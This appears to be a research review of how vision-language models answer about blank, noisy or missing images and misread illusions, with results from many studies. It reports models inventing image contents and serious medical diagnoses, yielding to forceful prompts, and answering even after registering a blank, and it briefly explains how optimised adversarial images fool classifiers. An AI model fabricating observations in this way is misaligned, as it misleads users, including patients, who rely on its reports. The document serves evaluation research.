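For simplicity, suppose every weight is +1 or −1. If the pixel values vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the score has a standard deviation of √n. A search can set each pixel value equal to its weight, so that every term adds 1 and the score is n, which is √n standard deviations above the average for random noise. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 values, so the optimised image scores 388 standard deviations above average. A random image has about a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring more than 6 standard deviations above average. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but a search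 can exploit them in the same way, by adjusting thousands of pixels so that their effects add up.

The evolved pictures prove that a classifier can confidently mislabel an image, but users wouldn't send it such pictures by accident. To measure how often a classifier is confident about ordinary noise, we need tests with noise and blank images that no one has tuned to the model.

### Plain colours and random noise

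Ahmed and colleagues tested whether it matters which kind of empty picture a model receives. They asked an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B 500 questions about medical images, documents, photographs and video frames, and replaced the pictures with black, white, grey or noise. Another language model read the answers and counted those that expressed no doubt about the picture:

| Picture | Questions answered |
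|---|---|
| Black | 72.6% |
| White | 73.2% |
| Noise | 73.6% |
| Grey | 74.6% |

The 95 percent interval for the black picture runs from 68.5 to 76.3 percent and includes the other three results, so there is no sign that the kind of empty picture matters for this model. These are only totals, and the model may have answered different questions in each case. The judge received only the text of the answers, but a second judge that was told the picture was black gave almost the same rate, 72 percent.

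Other open models did worse. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on a separate set of 1,000 questions with black pictures, and eight of them gave unsupported answers more than 80 percent of the time. The rates ranged from 48 percent for LLaVA-NeXT to 98 percent for Idefics3-8B. These rates don't show whether a model fails to detect that the picture is black, or detects it and answers anyway.

Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, looked at what a model describes in a black picture. They gave Llama 3.2 11B Vision a picture and a sentence, and asked whether the picture showed that the sentence was true ("entailment"), contradicted it, or did not provide enough information ("neutral"). The researchers then replaced all the pictures with black ones, for which "neutral" is the right answer. They used two prompts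 that differed only in the order of the three labels:

| Answers | Real photographs | Random crops | Black pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Entailment", prompt 1 | 57% | 46% | 84% |
| "Entailment", prompt 2 | 83% | 59% | 90% |
| "Neutral", prompt 1 | 33% | 51% | 15% |
| "Neutral", prompt 2 | 11% | 37% | 9% |

The model answered "neutral", meaning that it had too little information, more often when the photographs were cropped, as it should. But it chose "neutral" even less often on black pictures than on complete photographs.

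When asked for reasons, the model described scenes that matched the sentence, such as two people in basketball jerseys for a sentence about basketball players, or a person at a sink for one about a man washing dishes. Pitta and colleagues measured how closely the model's explanations resembled those that people had written about the original photographs. The explanations for black pictures scored 0.871, slightly higher than the 0.866 to 0.869 for real ones, so a model can give a plausible explanation without using the picture.

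Pitta and colleagues conclude that the model makes little use of pictures, partly because replacing the photographs with black pictures lowered its accuracy only from 44.5 to 36.0 percent with one prompt and from 41.3 to 36.9 percent with the other. However, they scored the answers about black pictures against the labels for the original photographs, and a model that always answered "entailment" would score 35 percent that way. The fall was small mainly because the model had done so badly with the real photographs. The scenes the model invented are better evidence, although the researchers give examples rather than a count, and they ran each test once on one model.

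Answers to medical questions can be more ambiguous. In one case from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Aya-Vision-32B received a blank picture and a question about opacities, or cloudy areas, near the right kidney. The model answered that the opacities were "not clearly identifiable", which the paper counts as a mirage. This answer sounds cautious but still implies that there are opacities. When given an unrelated picture, the model identified them as calcifications. A scoring rule that treats any expression of doubt as correct would accept the first answer and reject the second.

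### Images that were never sent

Asadi and colleagues sent vision-language models questions that refer to a picture, but left the picture out. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray".

In a test of several leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models described missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time on average. The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish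 at one setting and Chinese at another.

GPT-5 judged the answers, and an answer counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. A refusal for another reason, such as a policy against medical advice, could have counted as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues later checked the same judging instructions against human labels, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge agreed well with people on blank pictures but counted too many mirages when the picture was unrelated to the question. The agreement on blank pictures gives some support to the rates on Phantom-0, but neither check covered answers to missing pictures.

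Two common additions to the prompt made the problem worse. An instruction to act as a helpful assistant and base statements on the visual evidence led most models to describe the missing pictures 90 to 100 percent of the time. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The models detected the missing picture more often in ordinary chat apps than through the API. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards, but the line about an attachment seemed to disable these too.

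When an upload fails in a software pipeline, both additions are likely to be present. A developer may use the same instruction for every request, and a program may report an attachment that never arrived.

More recent models don't always answer, and how often they do depends heavily on the type of question. Ahmed and colleagues removed the pictures from 4,751 questions and gave the questions to five models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the models answered 86 percent of the questions about microscope images and almost never declined, but they answered only 33 percent of the questions about text in photographs and declined 49 percent. The format may matter as much as the subject, because the microscopy questions were all multiple-choice and nearly all of those about text were open-ended. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79 percent of the questions,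 possibly because of the limit on output length, so the averages understate how readily the other models answer.

### Diseases in scans that don't exist

Asadi and colleagues tested which diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro invents when asked about a medical image that isn't attached. They asked it to describe a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a tissue slide or a photograph of a mole, and to give a final diagnosis. They repeated each of the five requests 200 times with different random seeds.

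"Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but disease diagnoses together outnumbered them. Many of the diseases were serious, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

This was a demanding test because the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment and asked for a diagnosis. The 200 runs show how one model's answers to one prompt vary, not how often patients would receive a false diagnosis in practice. The false diagnoses might lean towards disease because they match the images people usually ask about. Someone who photographs a mole, for example, probably has a reason to worry.

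A made-up normal result can be harmful too. In one Phantom-0 example, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray it never received and reported no acute abnormality. A patient with pneumonia whose upload failed could take that as reassurance.

### Why guessing lowered the score

Models can also get questions right without the picture. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and defined a mirage score:

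mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Each model's average mirage score, which is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, was between 70 and 80 percent. The score includes lucky guesses, so it isn't the share of answers the models knew. On yes/no questions, a model that is right 80 percent of the time with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent.

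But luck can't explain everything. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The wording and structure of the questions evidently gave away many of the answers.

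They then asked GPT-5.1 questions without images in two ways. In one, they asked as if the image were there. In the other, they told the model that the image was missing and that it should make its best guess. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, telling it to guess lowered its accuracy in 23 subjects, raised it in 5 and made no difference in 2.

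Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that a model told to guess relies on what it can openly infer from the question, whereas one that proceeds as if it had an image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. That is possible, but the instruction to guess also asked the model to write down its reason and made the prompt less like the benchmark's usual format. Either change could have lowered accuracy. The experiment does show that asking a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer without an image.

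To correct benchmarks for this, the researchers proposed B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed 74 to 77 percent of the questions in three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed in two of them. Many of the removed questions may be good ones that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49 percent of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models and found that it flagged 61 percent of their multiple-choice questions, while pure guessing would have flagged 70 percent. It flagged 17.5 percent of open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare.

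### Does a missing image predict the answer to noise?

A model may answer differently when it gets no image than when it gets noise or a grey rectangle, because only a missing image leaves it without visual tokens. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) compared all three cases in a driving simulator. The models saw a road from above and had to choose whether to stop, slow down, go straight or steer left or right. The researchers took 144 road images and repeated each request with a grey rectangle, random coloured noise and no image.

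| Actions chosen | Real road | Grey | Noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Stop 57, left 50, slow 37 | Stop 144 | Stop 144 | Stop 144 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | Slow 142, straight 2 | Stop 144 | Stop 144 | Stop 144 |
| Cosmos3 | Straight 86, slow 32, stop 13, right 8, left 5 | Slow | Stop | Probably slow |

The last entry is an inference from two matching figures. Without an image, Cosmos3 chose the same action as on the real road 22.2 percent of the time, and it chose to slow down on the real road 22.2 percent of the time.

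Qwen2.5-VL-72B and MiniCPM-V 4.5 chose to stop for all three empty inputs, which is sensible for a driver who can't see. But a model can pass this test and still make little use of what a road image shows. MiniCPM-V 4.5 chose to slow down for nearly every real image, whether or not there was an obstacle ahead. Qwen2.5-VL-72B responded to distance, stopping when the vehicle ahead was close and steering left when it was far away.

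Cosmos3 distinguished grey from noise, and it kept driving when shown grey. SmolVLM, a smaller model, chose the same action for a grey rectangle as for the real road 90 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time when it had no image. Someone who had tested SmolVLM only without images would have concluded that its decisions depended heavily on what the image showed.

de Curtò and colleagues also sent each real image twice, which turned out to be essential. Kimi-K3 changed its action on 77 percent of the images when grey replaced the road, and so appeared to notice. But it also changed its action 79 percent of the time when it received the same road image again. Its answers were close to random, at least with the settings the researchers used.

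Driving actions are an indirect measure of whether a model detects an empty picture, because none of the five options means "I can't see anything". A model that stops may have detected that the picture is empty, or stopping may be its default. Safe driving isn't proof of detection either. In the same simulator, always slowing down led to crashes in 3 percent of drives, compared with 38 percent for a scripted controller that knew where the other vehicles were.

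Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked seven open models whether particular objects were in a picture and let them answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The degraded pictures still contained some information. In one version, black covered three-quarters of the picture, and the other was a mixture of three-quarters noise and one-quarter original.

| Answered "unknown" | Original | Mostly black | Mostly noise | No image |
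|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| Molmo 7B | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B usually answered "unknown" when the picture was mostly noise, but never when there was no picture. InternVL3-8B rarely answered "unknown" in either case, but did so more often with no picture than with noise. A model's response to a missing image is therefore a poor guide to its response to noise.

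The difference between the results for black and noisy pictures is harder to interpret, because a quarter of the mostly black picture remained clear and the object in question may have been in that part. When Lan and colleagues allowed only yes or no, the models were right 76 to 81 percent of the time on mostly black pictures and 54 to 75 percent on mostly noisy ones, so "unknown" was a more justified answer for the noisy ones. This doesn't justify the models' answers when there was no picture, since they then scored 50 to 57 percent with only yes or no available, about the same as guessing.

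The effect of a prompt may not carry over from missing to blank images either. Asadi and colleagues found that the instruction to rely on visual evidence made most of the models they tested more likely to describe a missing picture. But when Ahmed and colleagues gave the instruction to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a black picture, unsupported answers fell from 72 to 53 percent. The instruction may help when the model has a picture to check, even a black one, and do harm when its wording is the only sign that a picture exists. The two studies used different models and questions, so testing this explanation would require giving the same model the same questions with noise, with a black picture and with no picture.

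## How the question supplies the meaning

The question "What is the person doing?" presupposes that the picture contains a person, and it has no true answer if the picture doesn't. "Is there a person in this picture?" doesn't make that assumption. A question can also name categories, as in "Is this a duck or a rabbit?", or demand an answer. In all these cases, the wording can substitute for evidence that the image lacks.

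Probability theory shows how a presupposition can do this:

odds of a person, given question and image = odds given the question alone × (probability of the image if there is a person / probability of the image if there is none)

Suppose that 99 of every 100 training pictures paired with the question "What is the person doing?" contained a person. Given only the question, the odds that a picture contains a person are 99 to 1. If the picture is a patch of noise that is ten times more probable without a person than with one, the odds are still about 10 to 1 that it contains a person. A model doesn't have to calculate these odds, but training on such data rewards answers that fit them.

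Naming categories in the question narrows thousands of possible descriptions to a few. This let Chen and colleagues change the share of colour patches that LLaVA-1.5 called human from none to all. Demanding an answer adds no information about the picture, but it makes "I can't tell" a less acceptable reply. A presupposition can have a stronger effect than a demand. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered more questions about missing images correctly when the prompt treated the image as present than when it asked for a guess.

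### Telling a model that it is looking at an illusion

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, took ten famous visual illusions and made a version of each that contains no illusion. He also made simple control pictures for all but one. The Ebbinghaus illusion shows how the test works:

1. In the original, a red and a blue circle are the same size, but the circles around them make one look bigger.
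2. In the altered version, the surrounding circles remain, but the red circle really is bigger.
3. The control tests whether the model can compare two circles in a simpler picture.
4. Ullman asked "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" For the altered version and the control, only the true answer counted as correct.
5. He then repeated the question with "In the following visual illusion" in front of it.

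That opening phrase is false for the altered version because it implies that the circles only seem to differ. A model that relies on the phrase will answer that they are the same size.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, the leading models in the test, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions even without the phrase. With the phrase, they treated all or nearly all of them as illusions and also did worse on the controls. The phrase had little effect on five other models, which did poorly with either wording. Ullman scored the answers himself and tested no people, so the results are more a demonstration than a measurement.

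*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) added human participants and asked both how each picture looks and how it actually is. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 for 17. The researchers then tested each model on fake versions of the illusions it had got right. In the fakes, the apparent difference is real. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 3 of its 21 fakes, and Claude 3.5 for none of its 17. The most common human answer was right for every fake.

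Recognising a famous figure explains only part of this. When the researchers removed the misleading elements from the fakes, GPT-4o improved to 11 of 21, but Claude 3.5 reached only 2 of 17. The wording may also have contributed. The question about how a picture actually is included an instruction to answer "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", which hints that the picture's appearance is misleading. People received the same instruction and still answered correctly.

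*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* found that the opposite instruction, to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions by about 64 percentage points, but its accuracy on the originals collapsed. If GPT-5 had started comparing the shapes, it should have done well on both.

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) varied the wording of the prompt in eight steps. The first prompt made a false statement about the picture. Later ones included a neutral question, a question about physical fact, a prompt that named the illusion and, last, one that stated the truth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking off and on, gave 460,800 answers about 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and their controls.

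When the question was "Which line is actually longer?", the models gave the illusion answer only 0.4 to 13 percent of the time. When it was "Which line looks longer?", they gave that answer 71 to 89 percent of the time even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. Those answers aren't false reports, because the question was about appearance.

The prompt that stated the truth then asked, "Even so, which line looks longer?", which suggests that one line does look longer. Watanabe therefore looked only at answers that named a side, and included drawings in which the illusion favoured the other side, so that a model that always said "top" would pick the illusion side half the time. Sonnet with thinking picked it 85 percent of the time, so its answers followed the drawing. Haiku without thinking picked it 55 percent of the time, close to chance.

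The false statement had the most influence when the picture gave the least reason to choose a side. When Sonnet named a side on control drawings, it chose the one the prompt had falsely called larger 84 percent of the time. On the illusions, it mostly went against the false statement and chose the illusion side.

In some cases, the models still gave the answer expected for a famous shape. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe's control turns the notches outward, which should destroy the impression, yet the models reported a triangle in 90 to 100 percent of answers. This control resembles Ullman's altered pictures. But the study has no drawings that keep the misleading elements while making the sizes or lengths actually differ, so it doesn't show whether the newer models would pass Ullman's test.

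### Pictures with two readings

The duck-rabbit is a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, so neither answer is an error. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 such images and tested 12 models. They gave each model two labels, such as "duck" and "rabbit", and calculated which one the model gave the higher probability. Then they changed the picture or the wording and checked whether the probabilities shifted.

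They conclude that wording mattered more than changes to the image, but their detailed results support this only for some models, and only for changes to brightness and colour, not rotation. Changing brightness and colour had almost no effect on most models, while rotating the image had a clear one. Replacing the labels with synonyms usually had a mild effect. Seven different prompts made little difference on average, although some models, especially two versions of CLIP, varied a great deal.

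The colour tint at full strength gives stronger evidence. It turned the whole picture into a single colour, yet most models still preferred much the same readings. If the picture is plain red, a preference between "duck" and "rabbit" can't come from its resemblance to either animal.

A hint has less effect when the picture clearly supports one reading. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) asked five LLaVA models to list the animals in the duck-rabbit and in newly generated figures of the same kind. Adding "It starts with 'r'" made "rabbit" more likely, and so did rotating the image slightly. But when the picture showed only a duck, the models almost never answered "rabbit", even with the hint. The odds formula predicts this, because a hint can decide between two readings that the image supports about equally but cannot outweigh a clear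 picture of a duck.

A question that names both readings can also make a model choose one when it otherwise would not. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) found ten two-way figures for which LLaVA-1.6 almost never chose a reading when asked to describe them. For instance, it called one "a wireframe drawing of a cube" without saying whether the view was from above or below. When Agate asked "Is this an X or a Y?", the model chose a reading for all ten. For three of them, all cubes, its answers split about evenly.

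Agate concludes that the model had information about the readings all along but didn't report it. A forced choice can't show that, since a model may also choose a side for a blank square. Agate's better evidence is that features associated with both readings were active inside the model for 50 of 69 figures.

### Naming a possible answer

Even "Is there a 20 in this picture?" puts an answer into the model's input. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBlindnessEval*, tested this with 500 pictures modelled on colour-blindness plates, in which coloured dots form a number. They asked about the right number, asked about a wrong one, and asked openly which number was there. The last two columns apply the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to their results:

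| | Yes to the right number | Yes to a wrong number | Right when asked openly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 45% | 31% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 22% | 34% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 97% | 92% | 4% | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.5 | 2.6 |

Qwen2-VL-72B accepted 97 percent of the correct numbers, but it also accepted nearly every wrong one, so the high score is not evidence of excellent vision. Claude 3 Haiku was about as poor at telling the numbers apart but almost always said no. Haiku's d′ is only a rough estimate because it is based on five yes answers.

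The prompt can also reverse the tendency to answer yes. When Ling and colleagues added two worked examples, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, Qwen2-VL-72B accepted only 0.4 percent of the right numbers. Without examples, it accepted 98 percent of the right numbers and 4 percent of the wrong ones on pictures that lacked the distracting background dots. The tendency to answer yes therefore did the most harm when the number was hard to see.

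### Demanding an answer

Ghost-100 is a set of 800 synthetic images in which the requested content is illegible or absent. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, expanded it from the six-category version in *Tone Matters* (2026). It now has eight categories of 100 images each:

- Three show text, such as a name badge, that is blurred, meaningless or blank.
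- Three show clocks or number displays from which nobody can read a time.
- One shows scenes that lack an object people would expect there.
- One shows people who seem to be using an object that is missing, such as a speaker without a microphone.

Each image comes with five increasingly forceful prompts. For a badge, the first asks whether the name is clearly visible. The second asks the model to try to transcribe it, the third asks for an accurate transcription, and the fourth says the model is required to provide one. The fifth orders it to give the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

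Jiang and colleagues used fixed rules to measure the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that assert an unsupported name, time or object. They also had GPT-4o mini grade each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for a claim with several invented details. They gave it the prompt and the answer but not the image.

DeepSeek-VL-7B did worst of the nine open models tested. Its hallucination rate rose from 39 percent at the first level to 64 percent at the fifth. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 23 to 42 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B from 21 to 38 percent, while InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14 and 15 percent throughout. Gemma 4 E4B rose from 1.5 percent to 13.5 percent at the third level, then fell to 0.1 percent at the fifth. These rates by level are safer to use than the paper's averages, some of which contradict each other.

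In one series of answers about an unreadable clock, the model went from giving no time to giving an exact one as the pressure increased. Its first-level answer was that the time was not clearly visible, and its second was that the time was difficult to determine. The third and fourth answers gave about 10:10 and added that clock advertisements often use this time. The fifth gave 9:07.

The prompts Jiang and colleagues used change the task as well as the tone, although they say they varied only tone. The first badge prompt asks whether the name is visible, and the later ones assume that it is. For missing objects, the fourth prompt tells the model to lean towards "present" when uncertain, and the fifth tells it to answer "present" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that obeys is applying the criterion it was given, so its answer is poor evidence of how it would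 answer a neutral question. The main results also include 83 images, out of 800, that failed an automated check of whether they met the design.

### When going along with the question is reasonable

People often accept a speaker's false presupposition without comment so that the conversation can go on, which philosophers of language call accommodation. If someone points at a train and asks what colour the bus is, answering "red" may be more helpful than correcting the word "bus". On this view, a model that answers a question about a person who isn't in the image is only doing what a cooperative listener would do.

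*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 20 models correct such mistakes. In each of 1,080 conversations about a picture, the user described something correctly for three turns and then wrongly for seven. On average, the models corrected a wrong identity, such as "bus" for a train, 56 percent of the time, a wrong attribute 41 percent of the time and a wrong location 15 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues don't count the other answers as errors, because a model may leave a mistake uncorrected either to be cooperative or because it didn't notice it.

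Cooperation can excuse a wrong answer if correcting the mistaken words makes it true and still tells the user what they wanted to know. If a model says "the bus is red" about a picture of a red train, the answer can be corrected to "the train is red". But if a model looks at random noise and answers that the person is walking, the picture contains nothing that could replace "the person" in the answer. Cooperation is also a weak excuse when the mistaken part matters in itself. For example, a doctor who asks how large a tumour is needs to know if the scan shows no tumour.

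Asking "Is there a person in this picture?" in a separate conversation tests whether a model detected that the person was missing. If the answer is no, but the model describes what the person is doing when a question presupposes one, the presupposition changed its report. If the answer is yes and the model also describes the person, the presupposition isn't needed to explain the error. Because the control question still mentions a person, researchers also need to ask it about pictures that contain people, to identify a model that gives the same answer for every picture.

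Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, ran this comparison on 258 photographs. For each one they chose an object that was present, such as a newspaper, and a similar one that was absent, such as a magazine. These are the average results for ten models without extended reasoning:

| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 76% |
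| Where is an absent object chosen at random? | 72% |
| Where is the magazine? | 45% |

For the two "where" questions, an answer was correct if it did not accept that the object was there. The models denied that there was a magazine far more often than they objected to being asked where it was. If the likeness and the presupposition had caused errors independently, the last figure would have been about 55 percent (0.76 × 0.72). So in most of the models, the two together caused more errors than their separate effects would predict.

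When Wang and colleagues switched on reasoning in five of the models, accuracy on the last question fell from 61 to 40 percent. Qwen3.5-Plus's accuracy fell from 75 to 37 percent, although it still rejected the similar object 78 percent of the time when asked directly whether that object was there.

Some of these failures may still be cooperative answers. If the question is whether the magazine is on the left or right side of the picture, the user may mean the newspaper, so an answer about the newspaper could be helpful. That reading doesn't work if the question is whether the magazine is to the left or right of the newspaper, because the question names both. Wang and colleagues combined the results for both kinds of question, so a user might have found some of the answers they counted as wrong useful. Noise and blank images avoid this problem because they contain nothing that the user could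 have meant.

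## Why models answer instead of saying that nothing is there

Even when a question presupposes a person, a model can reply that the picture is blank, and some models nearly always do. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the other models' failure to training. In their account, a model can often ignore the picture during training with little penalty, and the training data never pair a question with a picture that lacks the answer.

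### What it costs to ignore the picture

Training lowers the loss, which for one question is −log of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Take a set of similar yes/no questions for which yes is correct a share π of the time. A model that ignores the picture has to give yes the same probability r every time, so its average loss is

loss = −π·log r − (1 − π)·log(1 − r)

The loss is lowest when r = π. The best such a model can do is match how often each answer occurs in the training data, and its loss is then the entropy of the answer given the question, H(A | Q). A model that uses the picture V can match the frequencies for each combination of question and picture, which gives a lowest possible loss of H(A | Q, V). The cost of ignoring the picture is the difference:

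H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The term on the right is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the picture adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose that yes is correct for 95 percent of the questions and that the picture always settles the answer. H(A | Q, V) is then zero, and ignoring the picture costs

−0.95·log₂ 0.95 − 0.05·log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

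per question. With an even split between yes and no, it costs 1 bit. A model that ignores the picture is right 95 percent of the time in the first case and half the time in the second.

A penalty of 0.29 bits is small but not zero, so further training could still teach the model to use the picture. Ahmed and colleagues say their proof shows only that a model with a low loss may still ignore pictures, not that training produces such a model. They suspect that it often does, because the language model has already learned from huge amounts of text. If it can predict most answers from the start, the visual part has few errors to learn from.

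If this account is right, models should answer without a picture most often where pictures add least. Ahmed and colleagues checked this in their test of five models across ten subject areas. The picture raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents but by only 1 point on expert medical questions. Without it, the models answered 39 percent of the document questions and 80 percent of the medical ones. Across the ten areas, the more the picture raised accuracy, the less often models tended to answer without it (correlation −0.87).

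However, question format may again matter more than the subject. The correlation was close to zero among multiple-choice questions alone and among open-ended questions alone.

### Pictures that training leaves out

A model can use pictures well and still answer questions about a blank one. The training loss is an average over the training examples. If every example has a picture that fits its question, the loss doesn't favor a model that declines to answer questions about a grey rectangle over one that describes a person in it, as long as both make the same predictions on the training examples.

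Ahmed and colleagues suppose that a model fills this gap by averaging over the pictures that usually come with such a question:

p(answer | question, no picture) = sum over pictures v of p(answer | question, v) × p(v | question)

If one kind of picture is much more common than the others, the model answers almost as if it had received one of that kind. For example, if 70 of every 100 mole photographs sent with a request for a diagnosis show melanoma, averaging over them gives melanoma a probability of 70 percent. A model that always picks the most likely answer will then diagnose melanoma every time.

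People tend to ask about pictures of noteworthy things, which would favour noteworthy content in models' answers, such as the diseases that Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed when the scans were missing. However, "normal" was also a common result.

The averaging is an assumption that a model's answers alone can't confirm. If the model accurately estimates which pictures are common, the sum equals p(answer | question), the language prior. A model that constructs a likely picture would then give the same answers as one that goes straight from the words to an answer.

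Ahmed and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of training examples matters. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B extra training using only questions with the right picture. Its rate of unsupported answers to questions with a blank or wrong picture rose from 45 to 96 percent, while its accuracy on valid pictures rose from 49 to 56 percent. When the training also included blank pictures with a refusal as the correct response, the model stopped answering questions about blank pictures but still answered 92 percent of those with a wrong picture.

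Another possible reason for the extra training's effect is that most of the correct answers in it were very short, so the model also learned to reply briefly, which leaves little room to mention a problem with the picture. Telling the model to answer directly had nearly the same effect without the extra training, raising the rate of unsupported answers from 45 to 90 percent.

### Does a blank picture register?

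Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tried to find the stage at which the picture stops influencing the answer. They asked nine open models 1,000 questions about photographs, then repeated each question with a black picture. For each pair of a model and a question, they checked three things:

1. Does the blank register? They measured how much more probable statements such as "The image is completely black" became when the black picture replaced the photograph. The average probability per token had to rise at least 4.5-fold for one of six statements.
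2. Does the blank change the model's probabilities? They compared the probabilities p of each possible next token x using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical:

   D = sum over x of p(x | photograph) × log[p(x | photograph) / p(x | black)]

They averaged D over the 30 percent of positions where it was highest, and the average had to exceed 1. The third question was whether the model still answered, so another language model classified the reply as made-up content or a refusal.

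These checks produce four outcomes. Hong and Quan repeated the test with random noise in place of the black picture:

| Outcome | What happened | Black | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | The blank did not register | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Language shortcut | It registered but hardly changed the probabilities | 18.6% | 16.2% |
| Visual sycophancy | It registered and changed the probabilities, but the model made up an answer | 28.1% | 21.5% |
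| Robust refusal | It registered and changed the probabilities, and the model refused | 47.8% | 51.2% |

Hong and Quan don't use "sycophancy" to mean that the model is trying to please anyone. Earlier versions of their paper put visual sycophancy at 76 percent, but the rule they used then had counted 4,299 refusals as made-up answers. They corrected the figure and withdrew the claim that models had lost the ability to refuse.

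Models also made up answers in the first two categories, which brings the total to 47 percent of all pairs with a black picture. In about 60 percent of these cases, the black picture had changed the model's probabilities. But that figure depends on how large a change the researchers required. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 2 lowers the share from 77 to 32 percent.

Hong and Quan also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to tell black pictures from photographs. At the best layer, the probes were at least 99 percent accurate in all nine models. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels in three of the models, it did no better than chance.

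The probe results make "perceptual blindness" a misleading name. Most cases in that category came from Molmo2-4B, yet the probe could distinguish black pictures from photographs in this model too. The model's internal state contained information that the picture was blank, but this did little to make the model more likely to mention it.

The models differed enormously in what they did with a blank:

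| | Made-up answers, black | Made-up answers, noise | Visual sycophancy, black | Robust refusal, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 0.3% | 1% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5% | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14% | 18% | 4% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40% | 9% | 40% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46% | 68% | 26% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 46% | 58% | 34% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 77% | 58% | 40% | 18% |
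| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 52% | 72% | 8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99% | 79% | 32% | 0.1% |

Pixtral-12B detected that the picture was blank but answered anyway in 72 percent of cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93 and 98 percent. Results for black pictures don't reliably predict results for noise. Pixtral-12B made up far fewer answers about noise than about black pictures, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B made up more.

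Even Qwen3-VL's refusals may depend on how the question is asked. When Lan and colleagues offered only "yes", "no" and "unknown" as answers, Qwen3-VL-8B never chose "unknown".

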